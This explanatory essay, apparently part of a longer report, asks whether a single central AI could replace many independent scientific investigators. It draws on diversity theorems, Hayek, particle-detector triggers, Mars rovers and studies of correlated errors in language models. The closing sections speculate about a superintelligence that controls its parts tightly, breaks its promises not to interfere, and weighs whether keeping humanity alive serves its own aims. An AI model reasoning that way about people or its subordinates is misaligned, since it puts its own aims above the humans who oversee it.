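Suppose a machine has four possible designs, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Anna and Boris each start from a design and improve it until they get stuck.

| Starting design | Anna ends at | Boris ends at |
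|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3 |

Anna is the better designer. But a second person who thinks exactly as she does would also get stuck at 3, so the pair would still average 3.75. Anna and Boris together always reach 4, because each can continue where the other stops.

Hong and Page's theorem extends this to large groups. It assumes that the problem is too hard for any one person to find the best solution from every starting point, and that for every other solution, somebody in the population can improve on it. Everyone must also agree on which solutions are better and be able to take over a colleague's work. If the pool of candidates is large enough, the highest scorers are all copies of the best person and get stuck in the same places. In a large enough random group, somebody can get past each of those places.

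They also ran a simulation in which solvers searched a ring of 2,000 solutions with random values, each using a different set of three step sizes. The ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, and ten chosen at random reached 94.5.

In 2014, Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, showed that the theorem was false as stated, because it can fail if two solutions have the same value. Ruling out ties repairs it, but she argued that the repaired theorem is trivial because its assumptions practically guarantee that the random group finds the best answer and that the copies of the best person do not. She also argued that nothing connects the theorem's "diversity" with differences between real people, and that the simulation showed at most that choosing at random has an advantage.

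A trivial theorem can still correct the common mistake of choosing a team by individual scores alone. Singer, the co-author of the paper on AI teams, answered the point about randomness in 2019. In his simulations, groups chosen to be as varied as possible did better than random groups, so variety itself was helping. The same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found a more serious limit. In Hong and Page's simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so skill at one problem barely predicts skill at the next. When Grim's team made the values vary more smoothly, as they do in many real problems, skill carried over and the best solvers could win.

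Thompson is right that no one can use the theorem to decide how to staff a laboratory. The theorem also leaves out the drawbacks of diversity. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, performance first rises and then falls as a group becomes more diverse.

### Investigators who consider two theories at once

The solvers in these models differ from each other, but each has only one way of working. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (November 2026), Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin asked what changes if each investigator can keep several theories in mind. Their "pluralist" agents hold two theories of burning and a degree of support for each. In the older theory, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so the remains should weigh less. In the newer one, burning takes up oxygen, so the remains should weigh more. A "monist" agent has a single set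 of estimates, which it adjusts as results come in.

In one simulation, eight agents measured only the gas that burning absorbs and eight measured only the change in weight. When the agents shared only each theory's predictions, the weight group favoured oxygen and the gas group favoured phlogiston. Both theories predict the same average amount of gas, and the gas group apparently favoured phlogiston because its prediction was slightly more precise. When the agents also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

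In another simulation, the evidence changed from supporting phlogiston to supporting oxygen. Four agents saw the change clearly, while the other twenty hardly saw it. The twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory when the four shared their support for it, but not within the simulation's 600 rounds when the four kept it private.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude that models of science need pluralist agents. This conclusion follows partly from the design, since a monist agent cannot represent a change of theory. They also acknowledge that their agents do not invent theories or choose experiments, and that both theories remain available throughout, so the simulations do not test whether keeping an unpopular theory is beneficial. But the simulations do show that one investigator can maintain rival hypotheses alone.

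### What separate people contribute

Most of these benefits come from variety in the work, and one organisation could arrange much of that variety. It could run an experiment in four buildings, measure *G* with several kinds of apparatus, and assign someone to keep testing the drug that looks worse. It could also blind its analysts so that they can't tell whether their result matches the one they hope for. NIST needed a second person for this only because someone had to hide a number from Schlamminger.

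An organisation will find it harder to vary something that nobody has thought of. Animal laboratories differ in noise, smells, microbes and many other unplanned ways, and a centre that gave all its sites the same equipment and rules would accidentally remove some of those differences. Separate sites that make their own arrangements will preserve more of them. This is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's point about knowledge that only people on the spot have. Even here, the benefit comes from the differences between sites, regardless of who runs them.

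The strongest argument for separate people is that they can decide separately what deserves attention. A director can fund an unlikely idea, as Kitcher's example requires, but only after recognising that it is worth funding. In 1983 Australian gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's report on the stomach bacteria for their annual meeting. That September he presented the work in Brussels to a meeting of bacteriologists, who had their own programme committee and were much less attached to the idea that acid causes ulcers.

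## Whether one centre can work through distant sensors and machines

A single AI could collect results from thousands of laboratories and tell each one what to do next. To do as well as the people who now run those laboratories, it would need their knowledge in enough detail and soon enough to use it. Economists have argued since the 1920s about a similar problem, whether a planning board could run a whole economy.

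### Knowledge that stays where it is

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic, but objected that nobody ever has them all. A shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts change daily. They also get lost in statistics, which group together things whose differences in place or quality may matter. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

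That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge, which he thought a group of well-chosen experts might command best. The exception fits published theories better than daily laboratory work. Researchers also need to know which freezer failed over the weekend and which batch of cells is growing slowly, and they rely on skills they cannot put into words.

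Science also has no equivalent of the price of tin, which buyers can act on without knowing why it rose. In 2011, physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy found that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory 730 km away, seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Months later they checked their equipment and found a badly connected optical cable. A centre that received only the arrival times would have needed to know about the cable to interpret them correctly.

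### When headquarters should decide

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) says AI could weaken Hayek's argument by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own, and by letting the headquarters process far more data at once.

In the simplest version of their model of firms, two managers each run a café, and a headquarters can coordinate them. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns her café, she keeps it even if she and the headquarters can't agree on how to divide the earnings, so she has more reason to make the effort. If the headquarters owns both cafés, it can run them together.

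The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the headquarters directs both cafés instead of only hers. The autonomy α is the share of that effort's value, between 0 and 1, that she could produce without the headquarters. The parties divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each of them their average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. Central ownership then adds λ/6 to the manager's incentive, and local ownership adds 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership also gives the headquarters a stronger incentive of its own, so it is certain to be better if

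λ > 1 + 3α.

The multiplier has to exceed one plus three times the share the manager could produce alone. If she could produce nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. If she could produce 20% alone, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable, and if she could produce half, more than 2.5 times. Central ownership is sometimes better even when the multiplier is lower.

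The condition applies only once AI has learned from sales records and transcripts what the manager knows, because the headquarters can then own that knowledge along with the ovens. While the knowledge stays in her head, the café is worth nothing to the headquarters without her, and local ownership is always better in the model.

The other change concerns capacity. If there are *N* local units and the headquarters can process only *K* of them, the condition becomes

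λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With 50 units and an α of one half, a headquarters needs a multiplier above 7.6 if it can process ten units, but only 1.5 if it can process all 50.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that still favour local decisions. People remain better at some kinds of perception and handling, and at rare cases with little data. Signals take time to travel, and links fail. Machines, like people, cannot foresee every contingency, and the law or public opinion may require a human decision. They expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, but add that local decisions may be better in times of "turbulence, innovation or uncertainty", which describes most research.

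Much of the model does not apply to science. An AI that ran its own robots would not have to bargain with them or persuade them to make an effort, which would remove one of the main reasons for local ownership. Coordination still has value, but how much varies widely between sciences. In April 2017, a network of eight radio telescopes recorded the signals behind the first pictures of black holes. No single telescope's recording contained a picture, so α was close to zero. The astronomers had to bring the raw recordings together to compare them, and there was so much data that they flew it to the processing centres on hard drives, though the drives from the South Pole could not be flown out until winter ended. By contrast, a laboratory that tests a drug on mice can produce a useful result alone, so its α is much higher.

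The AI company Thinking Machines takes Hayek's side. Its July 2026 statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, argues that central planning failed because useful knowledge is local, short-lived and partly unspoken, not because the planners lacked intelligence, and that a central AI would therefore face the same problem. The company makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where people can state the goal exactly and nothing relevant is hidden. It sells tools for customising AI models and acknowledges that it benefits when customers use them.

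The two sides disagree about whether machines can capture know-how as fast as people produce it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, which linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers choose what each store stocked. Thinking Machines points to Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its production lines in 2014 to improve the work and teach the machines. Neither example comes from a laboratory. In science, nobody yet knows much of the missing knowledge, including the person on the spot. Being there helps mainly with noticing things, judging whether the equipment is working, and trying something else straight away.

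### Collisions that nobody sees

Some instruments produce too much data to send to a centre. Inside CMS, one of the two largest detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. At about a megabyte per crossing, recording everything would produce some 40 terabytes a second. According to Symmetry's *LHC physicists can't save them all*, CMS and the other large detector, ATLAS, each save only a few thousand crossings a second, or roughly one in 10,000.

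Electronics near the detector make the first selection. They have 3.8 millionths of a second to decide on each crossing, and they pass on 100,000 crossings a second, or 0.25% of the total, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Computers then examine these more carefully and discard most of them.

Physicists program this system, called the trigger, to keep crossings that contain something promising, such as a very energetic muon. To limit the data, they have to set the energy thresholds high. A new particle that produced only low-energy debris could therefore appear every day without leaving a record. Better software for searching the saved data would not help, because the trigger may already have discarded the relevant crossings, as CERN's *Smarter decisions at the speed of collisions* points out.

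In the early 1980s, software that processed NASA's satellite measurements flagged very low ozone readings over Antarctica as probable errors. NASA's scientists were still investigating them in 1985, when Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey announced the ozone hole, which they had found with an instrument on the ground. NASA's scientists could still use the flagged readings to map the hole because NASA had kept them, whereas CMS permanently discards the data from crossings its trigger rejects.

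CMS now also runs two programs in the first stage of the trigger that look for unusual crossings without a description of what to find, according to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026). One, CICADA, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the data from them. The physicists trained the network on randomly chosen crossings. It rebuilds unusual crossings less accurately than ordinary ones, so the size of its error serves as a score for how unusual a crossing is. A smaller network that approximates this score fits on the trigger's chips.

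The other program, AXOL1TL, picks out crossings that contain well-known particles, although its training did not single them out. It selects crossings with the rare, heavy Z boson more strongly than those with the lighter J/ψ. This shows that it can find unusual events, but it also fits a criticism in *DECADE* (2025), which reports that such triggers are more likely to keep high-momentum events. They may therefore miss some of the same low-momentum events as the older rules. *DECADE* proposes adjusting the threshold so that a crossing's chance of being kept no longer depends on its momentum.

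CMS also saves brief summaries of many crossings that pass the first stage but fail the second, as the physicist Matt Strassler explains on his blog, Of Particular Significance. LHCb, a smaller detector at the same collider, has removed the first stage. Since 2022 it has sent data from every crossing, about four terabytes a second, to graphics processors that select what to keep.

The bandwidth limit therefore moves as technology improves. While it remains, a centre that cannot bring in all the data has to send out rules for which data to keep, and those rules reflect its expectations. The CMS electronics apply such rules, so they don't provide a separate viewpoint even though they are close to the collisions.

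### What it costs to keep observers apart

A centre may also have many unreliable observers of the same thing. In *The CEO problem*, Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan (1996) imagined a chief executive who wants to follow a competitor's decisions. Each of her agents sees a noisy version of those decisions, and together they can send her only *R* bits per decision. How accurately she can follow the decisions depends on whether the agents can talk to each other before they report.

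Suppose that thousands of cheap thermometers measure the same temperature, each with a random error of about a degree. If they can pool their readings, they take the average, and the random errors almost vanish. They can then send the answer one binary digit at a time. Each digit halves the range in which the temperature can lie, so the squared error shrinks to a quarter. If the temperature follows a bell curve with variance σ², the best possible average squared error is

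*D* = σ² × 2⁻²ᴿ,

which falls exponentially as *R* grows.

Thermometers that cannot communicate with each other cannot divide this work. One could send the first digit and another the seventh, but a thermometer with an error of a degree cannot measure hundredths of a degree, so its seventh digit would mostly reflect its own error. Each can do no better than send a rough report, and the centre then averages the reports. The squared error of this average is inversely proportional to the number of reports, and therefore to *R*. Viswanathan and Berger (1997), in *The quadratic Gaussian CEO problem*, proved that when the quantity and the noise both follow bell curves, no scheme can make the squared error fall faster than this as *R* grows.

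Atalik, Köse and Gastpar (2022), in *The Price of Distributed*, set out the exact cost. With unlimited observers, each with noise of variance *s*², reaching an error of *D* takes

*R* = ½ log₂(σ²/*D*) + 0.72 *s*² (1/*D* − 1/σ²)

bits. The first term is what observers who pool their data would need, and the second is the price of keeping them apart. If both variances are 1, the formula gives the following results.

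| Average squared error | Bits if observers pool first | Bits if they cannot confer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 726 |

The penalty is smaller for other kinds of question. If the centre must determine which of a few possibilities is true, the error falls exponentially with *R* even when the observers cannot confer. But Berger and colleagues showed that observers who pool their data can make the error as small as they like with a finite *R*, while isolated observers cannot. For a quantity confined to a fixed range, such as a probability, Vempaty and Varshney (2014), in *The Non-Regular CEO Problem*, found that the error of isolated observers falls as 1/*R*².

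A centre with expensive long-distance links should therefore let nearby instruments combine their data and send it only the conclusion. This assumes that the instruments' errors are independent, because combining data does not remove an error they all share. It also assumes that the quantity the centre needs is known beforehand. If a group of thermometers sends only its average, for example, the centre will not see a single high reading caused by a nearby fire.

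### Working on Mars

More bandwidth does not shorten the delay. Radio signals take 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a round trip takes 6 to 44 minutes. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give 4.3 to 21 minutes for the round trip, which is roughly the one-way time.) When NASA's Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its descent took about seven minutes, and its signals took eleven minutes to reach Earth. By the time engineers learned that it had reached the top of the atmosphere, it had been on the ground for about four minutes.

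The light-speed delay rules out steering a Mars rover by joystick, but it accounts for only a small part of the wait between instructions. Even with a 44-minute round trip, a scientist could exchange about ten messages with a rover in an eight-hour day. In practice, a rover usually receives one set of instructions per Martian day, because it sends most of its data through orbiters that pass overhead only a few times a day, and people on Earth need hours to study the results and plan the next steps.

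The rovers therefore make some decisions alone. Perseverance photographs the ground as it drives, builds a three-dimensional map and steers around rocks. Its predecessor, Curiosity, can also choose rocks to analyse with its laser. Scientists still decide what kind of rock they want, and software called AEGIS looks for it in the rover's pictures. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that, over 2.5 km of new terrain, AEGIS had picked the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without it.

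On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, which chose the waypoints using orbital images and slope data. Engineers tested the commands on a simulated rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and made small changes. They made one because images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples beside the route. Claude planned the routes on Earth, so it took over work from people at the centre but did not make the rover more autonomous. Anthropic said the engineers expected Claude to halve their route-planning time.

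The planetary scientist Ian Crawford argued in 2012 that people on the spot are far better field scientists than rovers. The Apollo astronauts collected 382 kg of samples in a total of 12.5 days on the Moon. On the last mission, two of them drove about 36 km in three days. The Opportunity rover took eight years to cover a similar distance on Mars. Crawford quoted Steve Squyres, Opportunity's lead scientist, as saying that a person could do most of what a rover does on a perfect day in less than a minute. But Crawford estimated that Apollo cost about 12 times as much per landing site as the Curiosity rover.

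His comparison is now 14 years old and came out before Curiosity or Perseverance had reached Mars. It also doesn't separate the astronauts' judgement from their other advantages, which included a fast vehicle, skilled hands, and contact with geologists on Earth at a delay of under three seconds. In 1973, a crew on Earth steered the Soviet rover Lunokhod 2 live across about 39 km of the Moon in roughly four months. Remote control with a short delay can evidently provide some of the benefit of being there. A capable AI on a Martian rover might provide more, though it would need better hands and a faster vehicle to match an astronaut.

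A distant centre can use only the equipment it sent, however well it plans. In 2024 Perseverance found a rock with small spots containing minerals that microbes can produce on Earth, though reactions without life might also produce them. The rover drilled a sample, but its instruments cannot determine whether microbes made the minerals. The scientists who reported the find in *Nature* in 2025 said that laboratories on Earth would need to examine the sample.

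### Minds too large to act as one

Delays matter more to a mind that thinks faster. For one that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, the longest round trip to Mars would feel like three days. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out how such delays would constrain very large minds. He compared the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time the system needs for one basic step:

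*S* = length / (signal speed × time per step).

A human brain is 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and each step takes a thousandth of a second, so *S* is about 1. If *S* is much larger, each part can complete many steps before signals from the others reach it.

A person's mind takes a few tenths of a second to act as a whole. Sandberg calculated that a mind working at this speed could extend over at most about 30,000 km before light-speed delays slowed it down, which is more than the distance between any two laboratories on Earth. A mind 100 times as fast could extend over only 300 km, but it could still direct experiments on other continents, because most experiments take hours or days. It would need local machinery only for quick responses, such as stopping a robot arm before it breaks a flask.

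Two of Sandberg's imaginary designs are much larger. Zeus is a solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km, which signals take about 0.03 seconds to travel. Uranos is a swarm of machines around a star, as far out as the Earth is from the Sun, and the average delay between its distant parts is 660 seconds. Both take basic steps of about a trillionth of a second. A unit whose components keep in step with each other would have to be about 0.3 millimetres across, and Sandberg assumed that such units would be "semi-independent".

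Sandberg did not think this would necessarily break up the mind. Parts of the human brain handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower processes step in when needed, yet people experience themselves as a single mind. He conjectured that a much larger mind could have many more such layers. His later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, describes a hierarchy of subsystems that are each synchronised internally and exchange messages more slowly. The highest layer could set long-term goals but could not supervise every step. In Uranos, a part that detected something unexpected could take 660 trillion steps before the news reached a typical distant part, and it would have to decide for itself what to try in the meantime.

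## Whether one intelligence can divide itself into many investigators

A mind spread around a star would have to let its distant parts act alone. A central AI on Earth could either run all its laboratories on one plan or split itself into parts that investigate separately and then compare results. Splitting is worthwhile only if the parts sometimes reach different conclusions, but copies of one program tend to make the same mistakes.

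### The argument for many AIs

Singer and Garzino Demo, two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, think AI companies should build varied teams of models instead of a single superintelligent one. They expect three benefits. A varied group considers more hypotheses, and one member can often finish what another started, as when Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA gave James Watson and Francis Crick the measurements they needed to work out the double helix. A varied group also keeps considering rival explanations for longer, because its members don't all find the same early results convincing. And it can combine caution with boldness, which is hard for one investigator. For example, around 1900 most engineers could stay close to the evidence while the Wright brothers took the risk of pursuing powered flight.

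The Wrights were bold, but they also disagreed with other engineers partly because they had different data. When their gliders produced less lift than published tables led them to expect, they built a wind tunnel and measured some 200 small wings.

Singer and Garzino Demo do not think current systems provide enough variety. Many leading models use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's sub-networks. But developers train these sub-networks together to reduce a single measure of error, so the sub-networks share blind spots. Prompting a model to criticise its own work has a similar weakness. If the training data left out a chemical reaction, the model will lack that information both when it produces the work and when it criticises it.

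A single owner, or even a single mind, could run all of this. The proposal includes artificial funding agencies and research institutes, which somebody would have to set up, and a superintelligence could do that as well as anyone. It could train a dozen different models, give each a laboratory, and read their reports. The argument is therefore stronger against relying on a single model than against a single intelligence that runs many.

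### What a thousand copies are worth

King expects AI to let thousands of artificial scientists work together on one problem. How much they add depends on how often they are wrong in the same way. As with laboratories that measure gravity in the same way, averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes. If *n* investigators are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as the average of *m* independent investigators, where

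*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

| Correlation between errors | 10 investigators | 1,000 investigators | Unlimited investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 3.3 independent investigators. A million would add almost nothing, because the equivalent number, *m*, cannot exceed 1/ρ. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 triples that limit.

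The formula applies when everyone judges the same question. Copies are much more useful when they can divide a large search. If each of a thousand agents reads different DNA sequences, together they cover a thousand times as much as one agent. But if the model tends to overlook some kind of pattern, so will every copy.

### How alike today's models are

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli counted the most popular label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72%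 of the time, about as often as the best single model, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent.

Giving all nine models the same reworded prompt, or making their answers more random, changed almost nothing. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families.

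Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on questions like these. The comparison favors people, because the correct answer was whatever most people had said. Many of the pairs are also ambiguous, so models that shared a reasonable minority reading would all be marked wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar results for factual questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. A tempting wrong answer would attract people too, and a 2024 review estimated that about 6% of the questions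 in this test contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, two good models may be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Adding more models hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, assembled 32 models and still got the equivalent of only about two independent votes on the same kind of question. Choosing the models differently worked better. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of variety by 25 to 56%. However, they used known answers to find these replacements, and an unsolved problem has none.

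Research also needs new ideas, which can't be checked against known answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

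*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to one request share a subject and a style, so they typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the models do still repeat themselves.

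When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how much people's answers to the same request vary. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they collected online. They also found that asking models for startling, original imagery made the most common idea less dominant, without clearly increasing the number of different ideas.

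*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an earlier study in which language models proposed 4,000 research ideas, and only about 5% were not duplicates.

### Where division has helped

Parts of a single intelligence can help each other if they can check an answer, even when they share every blind spot. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer. Across 8,262 problems, the text from two reasoning models contained more self-questioning and more changes of viewpoint than the text from ordinary models. In one chemistry problem, the researchers' software identified five voices, including a sceptical one that repeatedly re-examined the assumptions.

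To test whether this behaviour improves answers, the team used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. The researchers found a feature in a smaller reasoning model that was active when someone in a conversation expressed surprise, as with "Oh!" Amplifying it raised the model's success rate from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered the rate to 23.8%. In a separate experiment, models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to produce self-questioning text without any training in dialogue.

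The game suits this method because simple arithmetic shows whether an answer is right. Amplifying the feature also made the model check its work much more often, which may account for some of the gain. All the voices draw on the same stored knowledge, so if the question concerned a protein nobody had measured, the sceptic could raise doubts but not supply the measurement.

In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University described in *Nature* in 2025, one language model, GPT-4o, played a lead investigator, an immunologist, two computing specialists and a critic. Each role was a separate agent, and the agents held meetings to plan the work. They redesigned four nanobodies, small antibody fragments that bind to the coronavirus, to work against newer variants. People made and tested 92 of the designs, and two of them bound better to recent variants while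 still binding to the original virus. The agents did useful work, but the laboratory tests only compared new nanobodies with old ones, so they don't show whether a team of agents does better than a single agent.

Asaria and colleagues run a much larger system of about ten thousand agents. One person, whom they call the mayor, announces topics and budgets but does not assign projects. A few hundred lead investigators, each with its own memory and tolerance for risk, decide whether to apply for computing time. Three AI judges score the applications for method, value and boldness. Some investigators are sceptics, who compete for funding to test other agents' results and never exchange messages with those agents.

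The mayor asked for better ways to train language models, and the laboratories converged on growing a large model from a smaller one that is already trained. One laboratory found a small gain but could not say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. Another rebuilt the whole procedure, counted that computing, and reported that it could reach the same quality with about 30% less computing overall. Others tested the claim separately and did not all agree, which suggests that the laboratories are somewhat independent, though it is less encouraging that so many settled on one technique. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with unorganised agents given the same amount of computing.

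### Signs of narrowing

AI might also make human science less varied. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. (*Nature* published the study in 2026, with data up to 2025.) Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure breadth, the team used software to map the papers, with related ones close together, and then measured how widely random batches were spread. Batches of papers that used AI were spread 4.6% less widely than other batches, and the work that followed them involved 22% less engagement between scientists. Papers that used AI clustered in areas with plenty of data.

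Papers that share any one method might cluster in this way, so before attributing the clustering to AI, we would want to see the same measurement for papers that use, for example, electron microscopes. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, so they cannot yet have narrowed science much. Most of them also used older kinds of machine learning. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI score higher on measures of novelty. The two findings could both be right, because papers can each be unusual and still be concentrated in the same few areas.

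Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to study when such crowding does harm. A hundred research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision depends on several others. In each round, a team can copy a more successful neighbour, try a change of its own, or ask an AI, which can advise on only ten of the decisions.

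An AI that told every team to copy the leading team's ten choices reduced variety by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when those ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten, and usually only when teams did not consult it too often. Teams with broad expertise often gained at first and then did worse than they would have without AI, because they all settled on the same mediocre solution. Advice drawn at random from the top tenth of teams also helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely independent. Advice that fitted each team's other decisions helped even when the decisions were closely linked, and teams that used it sparingly stayed as varied as before or became slightly more so.

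A central intelligence would therefore not have to make its laboratories alike if it knew enough about each one. The simulated adviser could identify which change would help a team most, but a real one would often have to run the experiment to find out, and would need the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought planners could not collect.

### Which differences last under one centre

A central intelligence could make its parts different in at least five ways.

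| What differs | How far it separates the parts' errors | How the centre could lose the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Little where the errors come from gaps in knowledge that all the parts share | By letting the model's usual habits override the role |
| Training data | Potentially a lot, though most models now learn from much the same text | By giving every part the best data |
| Architecture | Little between current language models, more between different kinds of program | By copying the most accurate design |
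| Memories | Depends on how long the parts work apart | By circulating every result at once |
| Physical experience | Often a lot, including in ways that nobody planned | By equipping every site identically |

Kohli's nine models are a weak test of the effect of architecture, because all are language models of the same general type. The hurricane forecasts are a better test, since DeepMind's program and the conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards different states. Using different training data can make a model less capable. TypewriterLM, which learned only from text up to 1913, is mostly free of later assumptions but does no better than guessing on harder school science questions.

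Separate physical experience is the difference a centre is least likely to remove by accident, because much of it comes from the surroundings. The French balance for measuring gravity produced a different result after it was moved to Maryland. Something similar happened in Asaria and colleagues' system, although it exists only on computers. The laboratory that rebuilt the training procedure had to prepare its own data, and even its ordinary model performed quite differently from the first laboratory's.

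A shared set of goals would not force the parts to agree about facts. The doctors who blamed stomach acid for ulcers and those who blamed bacteria all wanted to cure their patients. The greater danger is that one centre would decide which ideas deserve resources. Suppose an unpopular idea is correct, and any given funder has a one-in-ten chance of seeing its promise. With ten funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is

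1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With one funder it is 10%. Singer and Garzino Demo make a similar point about hierarchies of agents, in which a cautious manager could stop a wild idea before anyone has developed it. They prefer competing groups that do not all pursue the same aims.

One centre could imitate the ten funders by giving ten parts their own budgets and promising not to interfere. It could also award some grants by lottery, which Asaria and colleagues suggest for proposals near the funding line. But the centre could still break its promise, and would be most tempted to when a part was spending heavily on something that looked hopeless. It might also keep tight control because it feared that the parts would develop their own goals. If the centre gave up the power to interfere, the parts would in effect be separate investigators.

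### Keeping people for their viewpoints

A superintelligence could use the billions of people who already exist as investigators instead of creating new ones. The blogger damianreloaded101 argues in *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* that this would give it a reason to preserve humanity. Every mind relies on a simplified model of the world and cannot easily find the model's errors by consulting the model. People are partly unpredictable, and when they surprise the superintelligence, it learns where its model is wrong. Data it generated itself could not surprise it in the same way.

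The correlation formula strengthens this argument. If a thousand copies of an AI are worth 3.3 independent investigators, adding a group of people worth four, whose errors were the same size but unrelated to the AI's, would more than double the total. People's errors might be unrelated to the AI's, because they come from evolution, bodies and cultures rather than a training program. At its best, the argument would protect people's freedom as well as their lives, since a population that the AI controlled closely would come to share its assumptions and lose this usefulness.

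But the benefit shrinks quickly if people are less accurate than the AI. An estimate's weight is inversely proportional to its squared error, so if people's errors were ten times as large as the AI's, those four investigators would add only 0.04. And the AI would not need many people. Kohli's estimates for groups of ten imply that people's errors on those questions have a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of people would be worth at most about 6 to 12 independent judges, and a hundred people would provide about 90% of that. Scientific questions are more varied, so they would require more people, but probably not billions.

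A superintelligence might also get more variety, using fewer resources, from artificial minds than from people. It could design programs that share neither its architecture nor its training, give them senses that people lack, and select them for accuracy as well as difference, whereas it would have to take people as they are. damianreloaded101 concedes that the argument would fail if the AI could simulate people accurately without using many resources. The argument also has a gap, because a person who does something unexpected reveals an error in the AI's understanding of people, and finding that error may not help with a question about superconductors.

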